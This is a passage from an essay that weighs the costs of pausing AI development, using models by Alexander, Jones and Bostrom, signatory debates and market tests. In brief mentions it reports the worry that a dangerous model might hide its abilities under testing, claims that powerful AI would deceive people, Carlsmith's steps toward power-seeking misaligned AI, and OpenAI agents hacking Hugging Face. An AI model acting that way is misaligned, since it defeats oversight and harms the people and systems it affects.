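The comparison between 20% and 50%, which seems to favour going ahead, applies only to someone deciding whether to give up AI for a century. Alexander made much the same point, writing that short, carefully designed pauses could greatly improve the chance of AI going well without adding much to the risk of social collapse.

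The needed cut of 0.28 points is about 1.4% of the total risk. Six extra months of safety research would be just enough if it lowers the risk by a steady 3% a year, but not if it lowers it by 1% a year. Nobody has measured this rate, and six months spent on models like GPT-4 might be less useful than six months spent on more dangerous ones. Still, a critic who accepts Alexander's figures has to argue that the pause would have achieved almost nothing for safety.

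The calculation makes several assumptions, and most of them make the pause look worse than it should:

- **AI arrives a full six months late.** If laboratories make up half the lost time, the threshold falls to about 0.14 points, although safety researchers then gain less time too.
- **AI removes the other dangers as soon as it arrives.** AI may add to some of them first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that systems just short of human level might help people make new biological weapons, which are what Alexander feared most.
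- **Social decline counts as ruin.** Alexander's 50% covers a slide into poverty and misrule as well as death, and countries can recover from the first. If only half of it is death, the threshold is about 0.12 points.
- **The danger is constant.** Alexander expected the social problems to take a few generations to reach a crisis, so the danger in the next six months should be below average.

On the other side, the formula counts only ruin. It leaves out the lost growth and everyone who dies of ordinary causes while waiting.

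Longer pauses are different. The table shows how much a delay would have to reduce a 20% risk, first if the danger is constant and then if it starts at zero and rises steadily. In both cases the danger adds up to 50% over a century.

| Delay | Cut needed, constant danger | Cut needed, rising danger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.28 points | 0.001 points |
| 10 years | 5.7 points | 0.6 points |
| 20 years | 11.9 points | 2.2 points |
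| 30 years | 18.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 50 years | More than the whole risk | 15 points |

If dangers other than AI stay constant, a pause longer than about 32 years cannot be worthwhile, because even perfectly safe AI would arrive too late to make up for the wait. On Alexander's figures, the longest delay he thought possible, from 2040 to 2070, would have to remove nearly all the danger from AI to be worthwhile. He said the 2070 limit somewhat reassured him about the risks of never getting AI, "but not completely". If the other dangers rise over time, a 30-year pause would only have to remove about a quarter of the risk from AI. The case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on when those dangers become serious.

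Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off risk of launching AI against dangers that build up each year to work out when to stop waiting. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background danger. On Alexander's figures, that means waiting as long as humanity's chance of surviving AI grows by more than about 0.7% a year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. Binder also thought that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even bigger risks, and that spreading safety techniques might therefore sometimes make an existential catastrophe more likely.

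### Jones on growth and extinction

Growth and survival can be weighed against each other only if they are measured on the same scale. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, uses a standard method to do this in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He values a year of life at about $250,000, based on what Americans implicitly pay to reduce their risk of dying. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

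In his first model AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and brings an annual chance δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should keep using AI until

v = g / δ

Jones tries growth of 10% a year, a deliberately high figure that some observers think AI could achieve, and a 1% annual chance of extinction, which he says is made up. This makes g/δ equal to 10, so society should continue until v rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is measured by γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so v rises slowly. Society should then use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, each further gain is worth much less, so v reaches 10 sooner. Society should then stop after four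 and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

If the annual chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not use AI at all, even when γ is 1. Doubling this invented number changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none, which is a good reason not to take a precise policy from the model.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single chance of extinction when AI arrives. The table gives the largest risk worth taking rather than never using AI. The "singularity" is an extreme case in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

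| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds little when γ is 2 or more, because wellbeing then has a ceiling. With γ at 2, Jones's average American already has six-sevenths of the maximum wellbeing that consumption can bring, so it makes little sense to risk that for the remaining seventh. Longer life has no such ceiling, so if AI also halves the death rate and people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter.

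Cowen's case therefore depends much more on medicine than on growth. It also depends on who is deciding because, as Jones notes, the poor have more to gain from extra consumption and should be more willing to gamble for it. One of Aaronson's readers made that argument on their own behalf, writing that as someone "not so privileged" as the letter's signatories, they would benefit if AI greatly expanded production.

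Jones compares using AI with never using it, so none of these percentages measures the loss from a pause. He acknowledges that waiting may be best until further work can no longer lower the risk, but he does not model the wait. His equations can still give a rough figure for six months. With γ at 2, growth of 10%, a halved death rate and a 20% chance of extinction, a six-month delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by about 0.13 percentage points. Even a person who would accept a 29% risk rather than never use AI should therefore wait six months for a fairly small gain in safety.

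Houlden extended Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code that had produced suboptimal solutions. In the corrected version, a pause is optimal in some cases. Jones later wrote a paper, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), on how much people should spend to reduce the risk, a question his first paper left out.

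### People alive now and people not yet born

Arguments from opportunity cost can also support caution. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the enormous number of people who could one day live happily across the reachable universe. He argues that every year of delay in developing the necessary technology loses a huge number of those lives. But he concludes that utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should try to make that future as likely as possible rather than to make it come sooner.

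A delay takes away only a tiny part of a very long future, while extinction takes away all of it. Suppose a civilisation that survives AI would last a billion years. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is then worth about ten million years of delay. On this view, the growth and lives lost in six months hardly count. But a war or an engineered plague during the delay could destroy the same future. Someone who counts future generations therefore has to apply the break-even condition above and ask whether the pause reduces the risk from AI by more than it increases the risk from everything else.

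Jones also finds that the acceptable risk falls towards zero as he gives the future more weight, even for infinite consumption. But the result reverses if AI also lengthens life. With γ at 2 and very little discounting of the future, a 91% chance of extinction is acceptable in his model in exchange for a singularity that halves the death rate. The risk is acceptable because future generations would live longer too, and the lower death rate makes the model's population grow faster forever. The 91% figure again compares having AI with never having it, so it doesn't justify haste. On the same assumptions, with a 20% risk, six months of waiting would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

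In 2026 Bostrom asked what would be best for the people alive now. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, circulated the abstract of his paper that February in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares building superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 31 million in six months.

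He supposes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately, rather than never, lengthens the average life if the risk r of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − r) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%. Most of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

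Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety improves. The table shows the best delay for different starting risks and rates at which safety work reduces them, before he adjusts for discounting or quality of life. The copy posted online as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has readable figures.

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
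| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make the most sense when safety improves at a moderate rate. If it hardly improves, waiting is pointless, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. With Alexander's figure of a 20% risk, a six-month pause makes sense if safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, but not if it lowers it by 1% a year.

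The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year, so that people have an average of 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year among more than eight billion people, or roughly one in 130. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young, and most of their deaths are decades away. If deaths instead start at the actual rate and rise as today's population ages, keeping the average at about 40 years, the 8.1-month delay in the table becomes roughly eight years. To break even at a 20% risk, a six-month pause must cut that risk by about one percentage point using Bostrom's death rate, but only about 0.27 points using the actual rate. Even the lower figure assumes the cures arrive at once, though Bostrom notes that new treatments must go through long trials and then take time to reach people.

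Counting only people alive now favours speed, because they will die without a cure and would each lose only about 40 years in a catastrophe. The balance shifts towards caution if future generations count too, because a catastrophe would also prevent them from existing. Most governments give little weight to people who will live centuries from now, which is a reason to take Bostrom's narrower question about people alive today seriously. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not on its own imply any policy.

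Among people alive now, the old, the sick and the poor gain more from an early launch than the young, who can wait longer. Bostrom adds that many people care about relatives of other ages, so an elderly person might prefer a later date for a grandchild's sake. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, then 58, was unpersuaded by the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead* he called arguments for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and worried that an AI catastrophe would kill him before he was 65.

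Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers have a human-level system, because they can then study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He expects the easiest gains to be gone after about a year. In many scenarios in his more detailed models, the best plan is therefore to reach human level quickly and then wait between a few months and a few years before using the system widely. The six months proposed in the 2023 letter is within that range, but the signatories wanted to pause at the level of GPT-4 rather than at human level.

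## Whether supporting the pause was a fair test of seriousness

A person could accept Alexander's 33% risk estimate and still think a six-month pause was a bad idea. But people soon began to infer what someone really believed about the danger from whether they had signed the letter. Economists preferred to look at the financial choices of people who were worried.

### Aaronson's four questions

Aaronson asked the signatories four questions. He thought Yudkowsky's camp, which he calls Orthodox, could easily answer all of them. Zvi gave his own answers.

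| Question | Yudkowsky's camp, according to Aaronson | Zvi |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same reasons have justified pausing the printing press, radio or the internet? | No, because AI could become to people what people are to orangutans | No, but the letter's worries about jobs and propaganda invite the answer "kind of, yeah" |
| Why six months? | It is far too short, but better than no pause | It is long enough to be useful and short enough that laboratories might agree |
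| When would it be safe to resume? | When people can explain mathematically why their AI systems won't do anything bad | When robust checks show that the systems are nowhere near dangerous |
| Were you calling GPT unimpressive until last week? | No, GPT-4 is extremely impressive, and so it is terrifying | No, GPT-4 is impressive, and future models are the worry |

The two differ most on when to resume. The Orthodox want a kind of mathematical explanation that people may never find, so their answer comes close to a permanent halt. Laboratories could pass Zvi's checks, but somebody would have to decide where the dangerous thresholds lie, and Zvi thought a dangerous model might notice a test and hide its abilities.

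Aaronson says the choice of six months confused him until a friend in academic AI, long sceptical of AI doom, explained why he had signed the letter. The friend and his colleagues had written papers about the safety of ChatGPT, but the papers became obsolete when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later, and they expected the same to happen with GPT-5. Aaronson joked that six months was just enough time to get papers into AI conferences, which Zvi thought "far too cynical". The friend's complaint is serious, because safety research is of limited use if it is always about the previous model. But he was not worried about extinction, and anyone who took his signature as a sign that he was would have been wrong.

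Aaronson chose not to sign the letter because he saw too many gaps in the story leading from training GPT-5 to the death of his children, and could not see why it was a thousand or a million times likelier than one in which GPT-5 saves the world. A reader, Pat, replied that Yudkowsky's plan made sense even at 50/50. That is right if the alternative to disaster is ordinary life, but not if GPT-5 is just as likely to prevent a disaster of the same size, because the expected harm and benefit would then be equal.

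He also said that one major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might change his mind. Alexis Hunt, the reader who wanted an 18-month pause, objected that AI would cause few tragedies that anyone could properly blame on it, but "a lot of statistics", and that this was worse. Yudkowsky's followers would object instead that waiting for a tragedy makes sense only if small disasters come before large ones, and they expect that the first real disaster may kill everybody.

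### Unimpressive and dangerous

Aaronson was "deeply confused" by people who signed the letter while still belittling GPT and mocking predictions of an apocalypse. He argued that if GPT-4 was dangerous because it was too stupid, labs should scale up as fast as they could, since GPT-5 should be smarter and therefore safer. If it was too smart, he thought the signatories should say so. He would have been less confused if they had said that people should also have paused the printing press to prevent Europe's religious wars, and that governments could have managed such a pause.

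The argument assumes that a more capable model does less harm by mistake, but the harm also depends on how much people use it. If GPT-5 makes half as many mistakes per task as GPT-4 and people trust it with four times as many tasks, the total number of mistakes doubles. Someone can therefore consistently think that GPT-4 is unreliable and that its successor would do more damage. Marcus worried a good deal about unreliable systems in wide use.

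This defence covers misinformation and bad medical advice but not the end of civilisation. It also supports limits on how companies use models more than it supports a halt to training. Aaronson's charge holds against anybody who called GPT-4 a parrot and an existential threat at the same time, but not against people who changed their minds when they saw GPT-4. One of his readers, flergalwit, suggested that a person could also consistently find progress in AI as a whole very impressive and GPT disappointing by comparison.

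### Worried people who did not sign

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. The statement required nothing of their companies, but their signatures show that a person could publicly affirm the danger and still decline to support the pause.

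Aschenbrenner did not want the pause because he thought an early alarm would weaken later ones, and Zvi reports that Aschenbrenner also expected the six months to achieve nothing. A false alarm matters most to someone who believes a real one is coming. Suppose a listener thinks a group is equally likely to be careful, calling for a pause only with good reason, or excitable, calling for one whenever a powerful model appears. If a careful group had a 30% chance of calling for a pause in March 2023 and an excitable group was certain to, the call would lower the listener's confidence that the group is careful from 50% to 23%.

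The signatories had not predicted a disaster within six months, and Zvi wrote that GPT-5 was unlikely to threaten humanity. Close readers therefore had no failed prediction to hold against the signatories, but most people don't read open letters closely. Later events partly support Aschenbrenner. More than a thousand laboratory employees still signed a new letter in 2026, but it avoided the word "pause", which Zvi counted among its strengths. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy called it the first letter of its kind to seem reasonable.

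Jessica Taylor, formerly a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a stranger reason for not signing. According to Zvi, she thought work on language models would not lead to human-level AI and was delaying it by distracting people. Someone with that view who feared human-level AI should want the distraction to continue. Hanson also refused to sign, but he saw little danger. A list of people who didn't sign would not distinguish his reason from Taylor's.

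Forum readers who largely agreed about the danger disagreed about what signing the letter meant. Some thought it meant endorsing every sentence. One would have signed a narrower letter that asked only for the pause, and another argued that refusing to endorse bad arguments for a good policy is a way of supporting the policy. Others thought that coordination was already hard enough and that people should sign anything roughly right. One critic of the wording concluded that the letter shouldn't be read literally and was an acceptable way to show how many kinds of people wanted to slow down. Leahy and Soares, who signed despite their reservations, evidently read it much the same way.

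If worried people can reasonably either sign or not, a missing signature is weak evidence that someone isn't worried. Suppose that 40% of the worried people who see a letter sign it, and 10% of the others do too. If someone had a 50% chance of being worried, a signature raises that chance to 80%, while a missing signature lowers it only to 40%. These percentages are invented, but a signature is typically stronger evidence than its absence when most people in both groups don't sign.

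### Who signed, and what they did next

According to Zvi, Cowen complained on Twitter that the signatories had not assembled an intellectually and politically broad coalition, and asked where the clergy and the politicians were. Zvi compared this to a venture capitalist assuming that founders who are bad at marketing are bad at everything. He saw no reason the pause had to be a winning issue in American politics, since at most four laboratories needed to agree to it. He wrote that the correctness of the ideas mattered, not who was saying them.

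Zvi is right that a poor list of signatories doesn't make AI any safer. But he valued the pause almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent, and a symbol of agreement works better if many kinds of people agree. So Cowen had found a fault in the letter, though not in the belief behind it. Zvi himself treated signatures as evidence in 2026, when he wrote that whatever else readers made of the employees' letter, they should believe that many people inside the labs were terrified. That was reasonable, since insiders know things that outsiders don't, and it means Cowen was entitled to ask who had signed in 2023.

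Musk's conduct hurt the letter more than the absence of clergy among its signatories. He registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada in early March 2023, about three weeks before the letter was published. He announced the company in July, within the six months that the proposed pause would have covered, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Many people concluded that he had wanted his competitors to stop so that he could catch up.

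The letter's terms did not forbid Musk from founding xAI or training the first Grok. Anyone could train models up to GPT-4's level, and Grok scored below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Someone could also want a joint pause but race if nobody else will stop, as the laboratories do in a prisoner's dilemma. But Musk founded xAI before the signatories had asked anybody to pause, so he can't have been responding to a refusal.

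Bengio also signed the letter, and then moved much of his research to safety. He chaired an international scientific report on the subject, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build safer kinds of AI. This change in his career is much better evidence than his signature that he believes AI is dangerous, but it is evidence of the danger itself only to the extent that we trust his judgement.

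In August 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders demanded that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI pause. In a letter that Zvi reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he quoted their past promises to stop under certain conditions and said that those conditions now held. Holding a company to a written promise is a fairer test than guessing what its chief executive believes. But the Anthropic promise he quoted dated from 2023, and the company had dropped its pledge to pause six months before he wrote.

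### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen, who complained that nobody had produced a proper model of the danger, wanted the worriers to publish formal models and expose them to criticism, as climate scientists do. One attempt already existed. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given the steps before it:

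| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build advanced AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways | 65% |
| This ends with almost all of humanity losing power permanently | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

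Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

This is less than Cowen wanted, because the probabilities are one careful person's judgements. Economists, including Jones and Gan, have since written formal models of AI risk, but these take the chance of extinction, the number in dispute, as an input and calculate what follows from it. Climate scientists can do better because they can measure how carbon dioxide traps heat. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how often systems seek power, and under what conditions, but in 2023 researchers had hardly any such data.

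Demanding a model from anyone who claimed a precise probability was fair, but it was a poor test of sincerity because people routinely act on dangers they can't model.

### What interest rates would show

In January 2023, two months before the letter, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish published *AGI and the EMH* on the Effective Altruism Forum. AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They argued that long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation, should be high if investors expected either explosive growth or extinction. A standard formula explains why:

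r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ (Jones's γ) is how fast extra consumption loses its value. A coming boom raises g and an annual chance of extinction adds to ρ, so expecting either weakens the reason to save. The table assumes that ρ is 1% without AI and that θ is 1.

| What investors expect | Added to ρ | g | r |
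|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| AI raises growth to 10% | 0 | 10% | 11% |
| A 5% chance of extinction every year | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| A 33% chance of extinction, spread over 30 years | 1.3% | 2% | 4.3% |

In early 2023, 30-year US government bonds paid around 1.5% above inflation. From this, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within 30 years. People who were sure it was coming were either wrong or knew something investors had missed and could profit from it.

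Interest rates are a much better test of whether investors expect an AI boom than of whether they expect a catastrophe. Growth of 10% would add eight percentage points to the interest rate, which would be obvious. Alexander's 33% risk of catastrophe, spread over 30 years, would add only 1.3. The real rate on ten-year American bonds rose by about two and a half points during 2022, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation, which had little to do with AI. The formula also gives a rate of 3% for ordinary times, twice what the bonds were paying. Investors could therefore have shared Alexander's fears in 2023 without visibly affecting rates. They could hardly have expected explosive growth, so low rates were as much a problem for AI's greatest enthusiasts as for people who feared it.

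People worried about AI usually reply that nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. But they could benefit earlier by borrowing cheaply and spending the money, though few households can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate without pledging a house. They could also bet that more investors will become worried and push interest rates up. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worth $55 when the interest rate is 2% and $23 when it is 5%. Someone who sells borrowed bonds at the lower rate and buys them back at the higher one keeps the difference in price.

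Investors who expect extinction can profit from being right only if other investors come to agree with them before it happens. Markets normally correct mistakes because people profit by spotting them, and extinction removes much of that profit. Prices are therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about, say, next year's oil supply.

### Cowen's puts

Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) gives Cowen's answer to people who say that nobody can short the apocalypse. He suggested that they could bet on falling or turbulent markets as conditions deteriorated, then spend the profits on relieving suffering in Somalia for a few years before the end. At a conference in Berkeley, many worriers had told him that the end would be a complete surprise because a powerful AI would deceive people. Cowen replied that this meant predicting that their ideas would never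 persuade any other investor. He asked why they should hold the view now if twenty more years of evidence would not persuade anyone.

This argument assumes that share prices would fall if the worriers persuaded investors. But an investor who comes to believe there is a one-third chance of extinction and a two-thirds chance of an enormous boom may well buy more shares, because he will be alive to own them only if the boom happens, so the worriers' ideas could spread widely while the market rose.

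The journalist Tom Chivers made a similar point in 2026. He expected AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He saw a smaller chance that it would kill everyone, which would make shorting pointless. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) recommended keeping the shares and buying puts well out of the money, options that pay only if the market falls a long way. He suggested spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of great alarm in which the owner could cash in long before everyone died. Since few people who worry about AI buy such puts, he suspected that deep down they don't think it will be so bad.

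Whether a worrier should buy puts depends on the price. Suppose the chance of a crash in any year is 2% without AI, and a put pays 50 times its cost in a crash, which makes it a fair bet. Alexander's 33% chance of extinction, spread over 30 years, is 1.3% a year. If half of the paths to extinction begin with a crash while markets still work, a worrier who shares his estimate has about a 2.7% chance of a payout each year, and each dollar returns $1.33 on average. Cowen is right on these numbers. But puts on share indexes have historically cost far more than they paid out, because investors pay extra for protection. If the put pays only 25 times its cost, each dollar returns 67 cents on average. The worrier might still want it as insurance, but he could also give the $5,000 to safety research, which might lower the risk.

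The calculation also depends on the assumption that half the paths to catastrophe give warning. Someone who expects the end to come without warning gains nothing from put options, however much he fears it. Cowen's test therefore measures belief in a slow and visible catastrophe. Aaronson made the same assumption when he said he would wait for a tragedy.

Cowen refuses to count long positions because shares earn a normal return even if the owner's theory is wrong. That is true of ordinary shares, but Yglesias knows committed safety people who recommend large bets on out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. Yglesias says that for an investor, the true opposite of the worriers' view is that AI is a bubble, and these bets would lose money if it were. Such a bet is a serious test of whether someone believes AI will be powerful, but not of whether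 they believe it will be deadly.

### The letters of 2026

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came out on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

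Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who took staff sizes from LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the open letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Zvi noticed that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was the one big lab conspicuously missing, even though Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter three years earlier.

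Missing signatures on the petition do not show that nine out of ten people at Anthropic think AI is safe. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post, categorically supports the petition, and its author did not sign only because of a holiday. The author's main worry is that very fast change will strain a fragile society.

The people who did sign held very different views. Dean Ball of OpenAI wanted any slowdown to be temporary and to leave AI progressing much faster than it was in 2026. He thought that with even moderate prudence things would probably go extraordinarily well. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction, or worse, at around 40%. Zvi approved of wording loose enough for both to sign. In 2023 he had wanted the Future of Life Institute to state its fear of extinction separately, but in 2026 he praised the new letter for not spelling out the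 full danger, because that brought in more signatures. Soares liked the loose wording much less. He wrote that experts disagreed over whether AI had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that if they disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

Critics accused the signatories of hyping their products or of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, answered that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. He suspected that the critics were partly afraid to believe the situation was so serious. This reverses Cowen's argument about puts. Both men attribute their opponents' position to a feeling those opponents don't admit to, and neither can check whether he is right.

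Some people did change position, most of all the heads of the laboratories. Altman had called the 2023 letter "sort of silly". The day after the new letter came out, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei signed the employees' letter and in September argued for common limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he still rejected a general pause.

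In 2023 Zvi would have been thrilled by a pause. By mid-2026 he thought it premature to force laboratories to slow down, because the tools for doing so were poor, but he still wanted to prepare. These positions are compatible, since the 2023 pause would have been voluntary and would have sacrificed little. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Zvi thought that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix its alignment problems. In August the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a frontier laboratory should be advancing capabilities, because the danger had become so great that stopping unilaterally was rational and would make it easier for others to stop. Zvi did not yet agree, but he was "a lot less confident" in that position than two weeks earlier.

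Another convert, whom Zvi identifies only as Nick, used to think that slowing down was pointless and that a one-year pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers, and came to think that six extra months might decide the outcome. By this reasoning, someone who refused to sign in 2023 but signed in 2026 may have been equally worried both times, and may have been right to wait.

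Alexander's position changed less. His 2026 dialogue defends the kind of mutual pause he had been willing to consider in 2023. Aaronson had said that a major human tragedy might persuade him, and the attack on Hugging Face was a serious computer break-in but not a tragedy of that kind.

Cowen also signed a statement on AI, though it did not ask for a pause. A Cato Institute podcast lists him among its hundreds of signatories, along with the Nobel laureates Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz. The statement says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and may bring vast wealth and large-scale job losses. It also says the transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution, which is hard to reconcile with Cowen's forecast of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year. He may have read the statement as loosely as Leahy read the 2023 letter. *Why I Didn't Sign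 the AI Open Letter* reads the same statement more strictly and explains a refusal to sign it, despite favoring a stronger word than "may" for the coming power of AI.
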